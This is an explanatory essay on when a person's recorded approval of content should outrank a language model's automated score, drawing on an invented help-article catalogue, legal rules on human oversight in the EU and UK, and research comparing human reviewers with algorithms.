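# When human approval should override automated assessment

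## What human approval and automated assessment are

Organisations that publish large amounts of text, translations or product data often keep two judgements on each piece. One is the approval of a person who read it and decided it could be used. The other is a score from a program, today usually a language model, which may score the piece again every night. The two usually agree, but organisations need a rule for when they don't. For example, an editor approved a help page last month and nobody has changed it since, but tonight a model scores it below the threshold at which the system rewrites pages automatically.

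If the score overrides the approval, the system replaces text that an editor read and corrected with text that nobody has read, and the editor may find out only when a customer complains. But suppose the model was right, because the company moved a menu three weeks ago and the approved instructions no longer work. If the approval prevails, it keeps those instructions in place and users go on following them.

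Scale makes both outcomes worse. Suppose a company has 100,000 help articles, all drafted by a language model. Editors have read and approved 20,000 of them, and the other 80,000 were published without human review. Every night, an automated job scores all 100,000 and rewrites or removes those that score badly. If 1% of the approved articles fall below the threshold one night and nothing protects them, the job rewrites or removes 200 articles that editors had approved. At a reasonable guess of ten minutes per article, the 20,000 approvals took more than 3,300 hours.

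The catalogue is invented, but real products have the same conflict. Guru, a company that sells workplace knowledge bases, assigns each article a "verifier", a person or group accountable for keeping it current, and also runs AI agents that re-check articles daily. The agents review an article even if a person has marked its verification as "Does not expire". If the customer has turned on automatic unverifying, which is off by default, an agent can also unverify the article. People can override any single decision, but nobody can revert a whole run. Guru's agents don't change an article's text, whereas the catalogue's nightly job does.

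### One article, from draft to rescoring

An article on how to change an account's billing address would go through a pipeline close to the one that Sanity, a maker of content-management software, describes in its *Cookbook* documentation.

A model writes the draft from a short brief, and automated checks then assess it. Sanity's example has four checks, covering brand voice, search-engine basics, links and factual claims, and each returns a flag and a reason. A check can also return a number, with a threshold that determines which drafts a person sees. Pieces that pass every check go straight to publication, as the catalogue's 80,000 unread articles did, so a published piece has not necessarily been approved by a person.

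Suppose the fact check flags one sentence of the billing article, "The change takes effect immediately." An editor can approve the draft or send it back with a note, which is added to the instructions for the next draft. She knows from the support team that a change made after the 25th misses that month's invoice, so she sends the draft back with a note saying so. The catalogue's pipeline returns the new draft to her, whereas in Sanity's example it goes back to the automated checks and, if it passes, is published without her seeing it. The second draft includes the point about the 25th, and she approves it. The system records her name and the version she read, and the article goes live with a score of 74 out of 100.

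A month later, the nightly job gives the same article a score of 52, below the threshold of 60, although the text has not changed. Someone may have replaced the scoring model or reworded its instructions. The same model may give the same text different scores on different nights. Or the company may have redesigned its billing page. Something is wrong with the article only in the last case, and the score alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

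### The basic terms

An *approval* is a recorded decision by an identified person that a particular version of an item may be used. An *approved item* is one whose current version has a valid approval. This definition is narrower than the labels in most software. In Guru, for example, a green "verified" tick can come from a person or from an agent applying a rule such as "verify anything that readers gave five thumbs-up in the past month". The agent's tick may be a good sign of quality, but it is not an approval because no identified person made a decision about that version.

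An *automated assessment* is a score or verdict that a model or a programmed test gives an item. Examples include the results of a link checker and a language model's grade for a piece of prose. It helps to distinguish the assessment from what the system does next. *Translation workflows*, part of the documentation for the web-based translation tool Weblate, describes an AI evaluation that records problems of accuracy, fluency and terminology without editing or approving the translation. In the catalogue, one job both scores and rewrites. The rewriting causes all the damage to approved work, and a company could turn it off and keep the scores.

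The *reviewer* examines an item and approves or rejects it; in the catalogue, the reviewer is an editor. The *operator* is the person or team that runs the pipeline and can start, stop or configure its automated jobs. The meaning of "operator" varies between sources, which can be confusing. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data-protection authority for the EU's own institutions, uses "human operator" for the person who monitors a system's decisions and can step in, which is closer to the reviewer's job.

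A *precedence rule* is a written rule that determines whose verdict stands when the reviewer and the model disagree. If a company doesn't write one, the verdict applied last stands, which in a catalogue with a nightly job is the job's verdict.

Written rules can give priority to either human approval or automated checks. In Weblate, once a reviewer has approved a translation, translators can only attach suggestions to it, and only reviewers can change it. Sanity offers a design in which a person always sees the piece, but the "approve" button stays disabled until the automated checks pass, so an editor can't approve a piece that fails them. Both designs are reasonable for some purpose, but a designer who copies one without noticing which kind of assessment takes priority may get the opposite of what the editors expect.

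To *override* is to set aside another party's verdict or protection. Each time the word is used, it needs to be clear who is overriding whom. An editor who keeps an article despite its low score overrides the model, and an operator who lets the job rewrite approved articles overrides the editors.

### In the loop and on the loop

Writing about human review relies heavily on the phrase "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three separate fields (aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning), which partly explains why people use it so loosely.

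In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two human roles by whether the process could produce its result if the person did nothing. If it could not, the person is *in the loop* and works as a gate. If the process would finish by default, but the person can step in to stop it or change the result, the person is *on the loop* and works as a switch. *Humanwashing* (2026) similarly describes "on the loop" as meaning that a human could intervene but does not have to.

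Changing a few words in a precedence rule can turn an editor from a gate into a switch. She is a gate if the rule is "Rewrite an approved article only if an editor agrees" and a switch if it is "Rewrite it unless an editor objects by noon." Baum and Laux observe that an influential scale of automation levels places these two options on neighbouring steps, as if the second were only slightly more automatic, although the person's role is different in kind. If the editor is on holiday, the article stays as it is under the first rule but changes under the second.

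The editor's control also depends on when she is informed. If she receives an email each morning listing what the job rewrote overnight, she can adjust the settings for the next run, but she can't stop last night's rewrite. Baum and Laux class this as a delayed form of being on the loop. It is easy to mistake this for greater control, and *Humanwashing* makes the related complaint that the loop metaphor blurs the line between having control and merely receiving information.

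People can also control a system by deciding, before it runs, what it may do. For example, a precedence rule can bar an overnight job from rewriting approved articles, so the editors' decisions hold even when no editor is watching.

The same editor can hold several of these positions at once. She is a gate for the articles that go through review, since they cannot go live without her approval, and at most a switch for the 80,000 others. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, add a more distant position, *over the loop*, in which people set objectives and look only at aggregate performance. They write that approving each case gives the strongest control but is the slowest, that watching for exceptions depends on attention that fades, and that reviewing aggregates scales well but reveals harm to individuals late.

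### Approving an item and approving an action

"Approval" has a second meaning in work on AI agents, which are programs in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, gives the example of a customer-support agent with a tool that cancels orders. When the model calls the tool, the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the cancellation. The same run then resumes, even if the decision arrives much later.

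In that case, the person approves an action. Once the cancellation goes through, the approval has no further effect, and no later score can contradict it. Approval of an item, however, stays in force for as long as the item is in use, so a decision from March can conflict with a score from April. The conflict over the billing article can arise only with this lasting kind of approval.

A company can automate the approval of an agent's individual actions and still have people approve the finished work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by default on most individual and team plans, the company's coding agent no longer asks the user before each action. A classifier allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A team at Adobe, one of the customers Anthropic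 names, uses the agent to keep pricing and promotional pages current across more than 90 countries. The agent builds and checks the pages without stopping for permission, and engineers then review the finished change.

Confusing permission to edit with approval of the result also does harm. Suppose an agent asks an editor for permission to edit the billing article and she clicks "allow". She has permitted the edit but has not read the resulting page. If a system logs her click as approval of the article, it will protect text that nobody has examined.

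### The principle and the two challenges to it

The principle is that explicit human approval outranks a model's assessment. In the catalogue, if an editor has approved the current version of an article, a low score alone cannot cause the job to rewrite or remove it. The score can still put the article on an editor's list or accompany a proposed new wording for her to accept or refuse. Weblate takes a similar approach, and according to its documentation, the AI evaluation "does not replace approval".

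This kind of validation has to be explicit, so an article that has been live for a year without complaint does not have it, and neither does one that an editor scrolled past in a list.

The billing article shows why the principle is attractive. The editor knew about the 25th of the month, but unless someone has given that fact to the scoring model, the model cannot confirm the sentence and may well mark it down as unsupported. The nightly job would then delete the most useful line on the page. A named person also answers for the approved version, while nobody answers for a fresh rewrite. Neither point proves that editors are better than models in general. Only measurement can show how often the reviewer is right when the two disagree, and the result may differ between billing instructions and spelling.

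Approvals can be careless or out of date, which is a challenge to the principle. The EDPS warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and Mitchell and colleagues describe an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In Baum and Laux's terms, someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgement is in the loop but oversees nothing. A rule that ranks such approvals above every automated score leaves their errors in place.

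An approval can also become outdated without anyone being careless. The editor read the billing article properly, and then the company redesigned the billing page. Her decision is now a *stale approval*, given under conditions that no longer hold. Translation software can compare a translation with its source text, and Weblate has a separate state for translations that need rewriting because the source changed. A help article often has no such link to the product it describes, so tonight's low score may be the first sign that the page is wrong. That is a good reason to keep the score even where it can't change the text.

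The other challenge comes from operators, who may want to run everything automatically, partly because manual review takes so long. At ten minutes each, reading the remaining 80,000 articles would take over 13,000 hours, and some of the early ones would be out of date before the editors reached the last. Guru's *What is Verification?* argues that content decays faster than teams can review it, and that manual checking typically reaches 8–12% of what an organisation holds. Guru sells the automation and gives no method for that figure, but the general claim is believable. It recommends dividing the work, with people verifying the most critical 10–20% by hand and overriding the agents where they disagree.

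That division leaves open what an operator may do to the hand-checked articles, which operators sometimes have good reason to change. For example, the company renames its product and every article has to be updated by Monday, but the automated job skips the 20,000 protected pages that contain the old name. The operator has no complaint about how carefully the editors read those pages, but they still need the new name.

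## Deciding whether a person must have the last word

The operator with a product to rename could ask the editors to reread all 20,000 approved pages, or could let the job swap the name and leave the rest alone. To choose, the company has to know why it put the editors' approval above the model's score. It could have had three reasons, each meant to protect something different.

### Three grounds for putting approval first

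The most obvious reason to give a person the last word is that they have information the model lacks, as the editor of the billing article did about the 25th. This makes the person more likely to be right, but only while the model lacks that information. If the company gives the model the support team's notes and the engineers' release log, the model may have the information about the 25th and also a record that a menu moved last week, which the editor hasn't heard about.

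A second reason to give a person the last word is that they have the right to decide. Suppose the company's head of brand approves a page that opens "Right, let's sort out your bill", and the model scores it low because readers prefer a plainer opening. Even if the model is right about the readers, it is her job to decide how the company sounds, and a prediction of what readers like, or even of what she would like, doesn't replace her decision. The clearest case is in medicine, where an adult who is capable of deciding may refuse a treatment even if the doctors are right that it would help. An editor who is legally responsible for a publication is in a similar position. People can hand over this right (the head of brand may tell the operator to let the job change openings without her approval), but the company can't infer her permission from the model's accuracy.

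The remaining ground is that people rely on the existing text. Suppose translators have put the billing article into twelve languages, support staff read its third step out over the phone, and a trainer has printed it for new starters. If the job rewrites the article overnight, these versions will no longer match it, even if every new sentence is an improvement. Reliance is a reason to keep instructions only if they still work. It also has less to do with approval than the other two grounds, because people may rely just as heavily on one of the 80,000 articles that no reviewer has read. A company might protect people who rely on an article without involving a reviewer, for example by changing text only on the first of the month and giving notice.

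Suppose the model disagrees with the editors about 200 approved articles every night. In its first year it is right about 40 of them, and after an upgrade it is right about 150. If the company cares only about who is more often right, it should keep the editors' versions in the first year and prefer the model's after the upgrade. But if the disagreements concern the brand's voice, the upgrade doesn't change who may decide, and if each article has twelve translations, replacing it costs as much as before. Greater accuracy therefore weakens only the argument that editors know best, and a company that relies on that argument should expect to revisit its rule every time it changes models.

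Most articles involve more than one ground, so the renaming case looks harder than it is. The new name doesn't cast doubt on the editors' knowledge, and the person with the right to name products has presumably chosen it. The remaining ground is reliance, so the operator should warn the translators before swapping the name, but doesn't need to ask 20,000 times whether the page is accurate.

### When an approval settles the matter

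Giving human approval priority over an automated assessment could mean that the approval settles the matter, or that it counts heavily but can still be outweighed. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz worked out this distinction in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He was writing about people and governments, but the distinction also applies to a company deciding how its software should treat an approval.

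Raz gives the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator bases her ruling on reasons that already applied to them, such as what they had agreed and what each did. Her ruling then replaces those reasons, and the parties can't weigh it alongside them because she has already taken them into account. Raz calls this pre-emption, and it covers only the reasons that the arbitrator was supposed to consider.

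An editor who approves an article has often already noticed its faults. Suppose she thought it was a little long and lacked a screenshot, but decided that neither mattered much. If the nightly job then adds 20 points for her approval and deducts 15 for length and 12 for the missing screenshot, it lowers the article's score for faults she has already considered. If her approval is final, length and screenshots play no part in the calculation. If her approval is evidence, it raises the odds that the article is good, but enough contrary evidence can outweigh it. Either arrangement can be sensible, but a company creates a problem when it tells editors that their approval is final and then feeds it to the model as one input among many.

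Raz argued that one person has authority over another, so that her decisions have this pre-emptive force for him, if following them would help him act on the reasons that already apply to him better than trying to work out the right answer himself. He called this the "normal justification thesis".

Following a decision can produce better results than weighing it, as the catalogue's first-year figures illustrate. If exactly one side is right in each of the 200 disagreements, a company that always keeps the editors' version gets 160 articles right. Suppose it instead lets the model prevail in the 60 cases where the model's confidence is very high, and the editors were wrong in 25 of them. The company gains 25 articles, loses 35 and ends up with 150 right. Letting the model prevail in selected cases helps only if the editors are wrong in more than half of them. Some models will pass that test,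 and this one passes it easily after the upgrade. So on the knowledge ground, the model can qualify for authority under Raz's condition.

Raz added in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) that authority is justified only where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself. That condition allows for the patient who refuses treatment, and arguably for the head of brand. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected in 2010 that Raz's account still proves too little, because you may do better by following a good financial adviser without her having any right to your obedience. I think his point is fair about the knowledge ground, since editors don't acquire a right to the last word by knowing more. The company gives them the last word because the results are better, and can take it back.

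Raz allowed the parties to ignore even a ruling that settles a matter if someone had bribed the arbitrator, if she was drunk when she heard the case, or if important new evidence turned up. These exceptions match the two weaknesses of approvals, carelessness and staleness. He also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a fraction, and gets a whole number, anybody can see the error without redoing the sum, but an error of several thousand may go unnoticed until somebody checks the sum line by line. A dead link or a menu that no longer exists is a clear mistake in this sense, and a program can report it without judging the whole article again, as it would have to do to give a general quality score of 52.

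### Where the law requires a person

For a billing article, the company can choose its own rule. For decisions about people, the law sometimes restricts the choice.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education and policing. Under Article 14(4)(d), the provider must supply such a system in a form that lets the person overseeing it decide not to use it in a particular case, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The overseer may use this power but doesn't have to. Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the second person for police, border and asylum work where requiring one would be disproportionate.

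Neither provision applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers. It says the underlying obligations stay the same.

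Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the outcome.

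In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to escape Article 22 by putting an employee at the end of the process. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so having a person sign whatever the score implies doesn't take the process outside Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed, but the regulation that moved the AI Act's dates did not amend the GDPR.

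### What counts as meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK has already rewritten its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new rules have applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation that makes a significant decision about someone by solely automated means must tell them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

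A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, though it requires organisations to consider how far the decision rests on profiling and lets ministers add detail by regulation. The ICO, the data-protection regulator, fills some of the gap in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the person should review the decision while it can still change, understand the system's logic and limits, look at the relevant data, and have the authority to reach a different result. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, so spot checks or having designed the system are not enough. Organisations should also record what the person did. The draft dates from March, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions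 as forthcoming.

The Act requires much less human involvement from the intelligence services. The rules on entirely automated processing don't apply to their decisions if a human merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. In Baum and Laux's terms, a switch is enough for the intelligence services, while the ICO's criteria for everyone else describe something close to a gate.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants more than the current law provides. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) highlights the committee's finding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not make involvement meaningful. The committee thinks the reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach a conclusion that isn't simply shaped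 by the system's output. These are recommendations, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

In the UK, the safeguards for automated decisions fall away once a person is meaningfully involved, even if the model's recommendation largely determined the outcome. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that older public law can partly fill this gap. Since the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, in which a minister overruled a council's school plans without finding out whether they could work, public authorities have had to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding. Huq would extend this duty to the AI system, so that an official who relies heavily on a recommendation should first inquire into whether the system is suitable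 and reliable. A court would step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, and the duty binds public bodies but not companies. Still, the same reasoning applies to any reviewer who sees a score, since she can't judge how much weight to give it without knowing how often it is wrong.

### Rules that restrict refusals more than approvals

Many of these laws require human involvement only when a decision goes against the person affected. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision, but the law does not stop software from approving care. Under the UK Act's rules for police and other law-enforcement bodies, a decision counts as significant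 only if its effect is adverse, whereas the general UK rules also cover favourable decisions. Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people to confirm a face match, but not the absence of one.

Under Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms can't decide users' complaints by automated means alone and must have suitably qualified staff supervise the decisions. Both the author of a removed post and a person who reported a post that stayed up can complain. The rule applies only after someone complains, so software can still take a post down before then.

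Rules that ban automated denials but allow automated approvals make sense where a wrong denial harms someone with little power to fix it. A patient may not have time to appeal, while an insurer that wrongly pays for a scan has a financial reason to look for the error. These rules work less well where a wrong approval harms the patient or a third party. For example, a ban on automated denials doesn't protect a patient whose insurer's software approves an unnecessary operation.

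A designer can likewise ask who suffers from each possible mistake in the catalogue. Wrongly rewriting the billing article does more harm than leaving a dull paragraph in it. But suppose an approved article tells customers to open the casing of a charger, and the model flags an electrocution risk. Leaving that page up could kill someone, while hiding it for a few hours would do little harm. The company could let the job hide safety articles immediately but not rewrite them, and an editor could decide the next morning whether to restore them. Similarly, UK law-enforcement bodies can sometimes skip the usual safeguards, for instance to protect public security, if a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable.

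### Reviewed text and the AI label

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, could apply to the catalogue itself. It requires an organisation to label text as AI-generated if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation can omit the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

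The billing article almost certainly falls outside this rule. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 limit "public interest" to matters relevant to society at large, and ordinary product descriptions don't qualify unless they make claims about things like health or consumer safety. An article about overheating batteries probably qualifies.

The guidelines require someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance deliberately and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spell-check, an editorial policy that exists only on paper, an automated review or a "cursory editorial approval" is not enough. In one of the Commission's examples of failure, a second AI system edits a site's AI-written articles and a human then corrects the grammar. The publisher must also make the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find.

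Under the guidelines, the exemption lapses if an AI system makes a substantive change to the text after the review. So if the nightly job rewrites the approved battery article, the company must either label the new version or have someone review it. This applies even if the rewrite is better, because the exemption requires a person to have examined the text and someone to take responsibility for it, however accurate the model is. A script that only swaps a product name would probably not count as a substantive AI change.

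CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* reports that the Commission and the European AI Board have recognised a voluntary code of practice as an appropriate way for publishers to show compliance. Signatories outside the regulated media must keep a policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the people and procedures behind the review, but they don't have to document each review. A company with a nightly AI rewriting job would be unwise to skip those records, because without one for each version it can't show that the sign-off came after the last AI edit.

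The legal status of the guidelines is not entirely clear. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they become applicable only on formal adoption, once all language versions are available. The Commission's web page for them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), describes them as adopted but, at its last update on 5 November, offered 23 of the EU's 24 official languages. Article 50 binds publishers whether or not the guidelines have been formally adopted.

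### The case against requiring a person

All of these rules assume that having a person in the process does some good. Ben Green disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, since in experiments they are poor at spotting an algorithm's errors. He also argues that the requirement makes matters worse, because an agency can answer criticism of a flawed system by pointing to the official who checks it. Without that official, the agency might have had to fix the system or abandon it.

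In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish warns that the official may also be blamed unfairly. She compares the person nearest an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the crew, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. The pilots received more of the blame than the design that handed them control at such a difficult moment.

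Elish's argument undercuts one reason for requiring human approval, which is that a named person answers for the text. If an editor has ninety seconds per article and a manager who dislikes rejections, her name on the approval mainly gives the company someone to blame when a customer gets hurt.

Defenders of oversight mostly accept these criticisms and respond by asking more of the institution. As Crick summarises it, Johann Laux's work on "institutionalised distrust" (2024) shifts attention from the individual reviewer to the competence, information and incentives around her. In engineering terms, Crick argues, an override button gives little assurance if people don't understand it, the organisation discourages its use, or there is no time to press it. Article 26(2) of the AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority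 and support. Green proposes a stricter remedy, under which an agency would have to show that using the algorithm is appropriate at all, and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before a public body approves the system.

This reply is reasonable, but organisations have yet to act on much of it. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. It is also easier to write a policy that gives reviewers authority and time than to show that they catch errors.

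The strength of each objection depends on why the reviewer is there. Green's argument is strongest when the reviewer is there for her knowledge, because if she can't tell good outputs from bad ones, that knowledge gives her no claim to prevail. It is weaker against the patient or the head of brand, who don't need to be better than a model at anything to decide. Elish's argument is stronger in those cases, since responsibility without real control is unfair however the company justifies it. A company can address that unfairness by giving its editors time and the power to say no. To rely on their knowledge, it also needs evidence that they are right often enough when they disagree with the model.

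## Measuring the reviewer and the model on the same items

The figure of 40 correct model verdicts in every 200 disagreements was an assumption, and a real company has to measure its own. To do this, it has to have the editors and the model judge the same articles, then use a better method to establish which of them was right. It can't get the figure from complaints, because many users who hit a wrong instruction never write in, or from a vendor's accuracy figure, because that describes someone else's articles.

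### Running the comparison

Suppose the company draws 1,000 drafts at random from those waiting for review. Because the drafts are new, no verdict on them is out of date, so the comparison measures only judgement. An editor decides on each draft without seeing the model's score, and the model scores it without any record of her decision.

The company then needs the correct verdict on all 1,000 drafts. For billing instructions, a tester can open the product and follow every step. Nobody can test tone or clarity that way, so the company needs a panel to judge them, perhaps three senior editors who have plenty of time, haven't seen the editor's or the model's verdicts, and take a vote. Checking only the drafts on which the editor and the model disagreed would save money, but it would leave out the faults that both of them missed and make both look more accurate than they are.

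The *catch rate* is the share of faulty drafts that the editor or the model identifies as faulty. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound drafts that either wrongly marks as faulty. If 100 of the 1,000 drafts turn out to be faulty, the results might look like this:

| | Editor | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty drafts flagged, out of 100 | 70 | 80 |
| Sound drafts flagged, out of 900 | 45 | 180 |
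| Catch rate | 70% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 20% |

A company needs both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, because a model that flags everything has a perfect catch rate. Some systems miss many cases and still raise many alarms. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. Overall accuracy can hide such failures. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

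The model finds more faults than the editor in the table, but that alone doesn't justify letting it overrule her approvals. Doing so would affect only drafts that she passed and the model flagged. Say there are 185 of those, 20 faulty and 165 sound. The editor is right about 89% of them, because sound drafts outnumber faulty ones nine to one overall and the model wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones. If the model overrules her, the company fixes 20 faults and needlessly rewrites 165 good articles. That makes sense only if leaving a fault in place is more than about eight times as bad as a needless rewrite, as it surely is for the charger with the electrocution risk.

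When an editor rejects a draft that the model passed, the model can be right more often than she is. In the same figures, the editor rejected 40 such drafts and only 10 were faulty, so the model was right about the other 30. An editor's approval can therefore deserve priority over the model's verdict even when her rejection doesn't.

These percentages are also rough, because the sample contains only 20 drafts on which the model was right to object to something the editor had passed. A few more or fewer would change the percentages noticeably. A company that wants a more precise figure can check extra disagreements, as long as it leaves them out when calculating the two rates.

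It is less clear how much it matters to hide the model's score from reviewers. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) gave admissions officers at a selective US university a score alongside each of 19,545 applications during one admissions round. The score came from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. Reviewers elsewhere may be easier to sway, and hiding a score takes almost no effort, so a company should still do it.

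The two admissions models also put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, even though the researchers used the same method for both and varied the historical data only slightly. So a comparison between editors and "the model" is a comparison with one version of it.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

A tester can check a rejected draft as easily as an approved one. Many organisations rely instead on later outcomes such as complaints, refunds or arrests, which usually exist only for items that somebody let through. A draft that the editor rejects never goes live, so no customer complains about it.

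Judging the model by complaints about published drafts can make it look much better than it is. Suppose it passes 100 drafts, 20 of which are faulty because they leave out something that only the support team knows. The editor spots 15 of the 20 and rejects them. The other 85 drafts go live, and 5 of them cause complaints. Anyone who counts only complaints will conclude that about 6% of the drafts the model passes are faulty, when the true figure is 20%, because the editor removed most of its mistakes. Nobody learns when the editor rejects a good draft, so her mistakes are missed too.

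Researchers have studied this problem most closely in bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. By law, the judges could consider only whether a defendant was likely to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. An algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age, criminal record and current charges, then recommended release or detention, and the judge could override it for any reason. About 83% of the defendants were released before trial, and nobody can know whether the other 17% would have missed a court date or been arrested again if released.

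That gap is large enough to make a simple comparison uninformative. Depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues narrowed that range by using the court's rota, which in effect assigned judges to defendants at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show roughly how such defendants behave when hardly any are detained. From the pattern across judges, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge did not count as a bad predictor just for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

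A company with a help catalogue can fill the gap more easily by asking testers to check a random share of the rejected drafts. Where a mistake would be harmless, it can also publish a few of them and see what happens.

Even complete outcome data measures what the reviewer was trying to achieve only if she had a single, measurable aim. The bail judges had one, at least officially. At sentencing, a judge may also weigh punishment and deterrence, so her decision is a poor guide to what she predicted, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note. Similarly, a count of complaints can't show that the head of brand was wrong to open a page with "Right, let's sort out your bill".

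### What happens when people override the model

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some twenty studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted the same things, such as who would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formulas did at least as well as the clinicians. Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula may predict that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he usually does, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

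In practice, such exceptions seemed to be rare. William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Clinicians did substantially better in only eight studies. They did relatively worse when they had interview material, so extra information did not guarantee better judgement.

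Those studies compared people with formulas, but in many organisations a person sees the model's output and then decides. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combines the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairs tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person and to underperform it when that was the AI. In an experiment on classifying photographs of birds, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the pair 69%, presumably because people who can't spot a fake review also can't tell when the AI is wrong about one.

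These are all averages across people, and the bail study shows how much individuals can differ from the average. Overall, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points (15%) compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin, and that 90% did worse than the algorithm while the other 10% did better than it.

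The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups had similar years of experience and similar politics, though fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. They differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After police arrested a released defendant for a serious violent crime, these judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

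The estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases each, so limiting overrides to good judges would be hard. A company with 1,000 test drafts and a dozen editors will have the same trouble. It can learn whether its editors as a group add anything, and perhaps whether they do so for some kinds of article, long before it can rank them.

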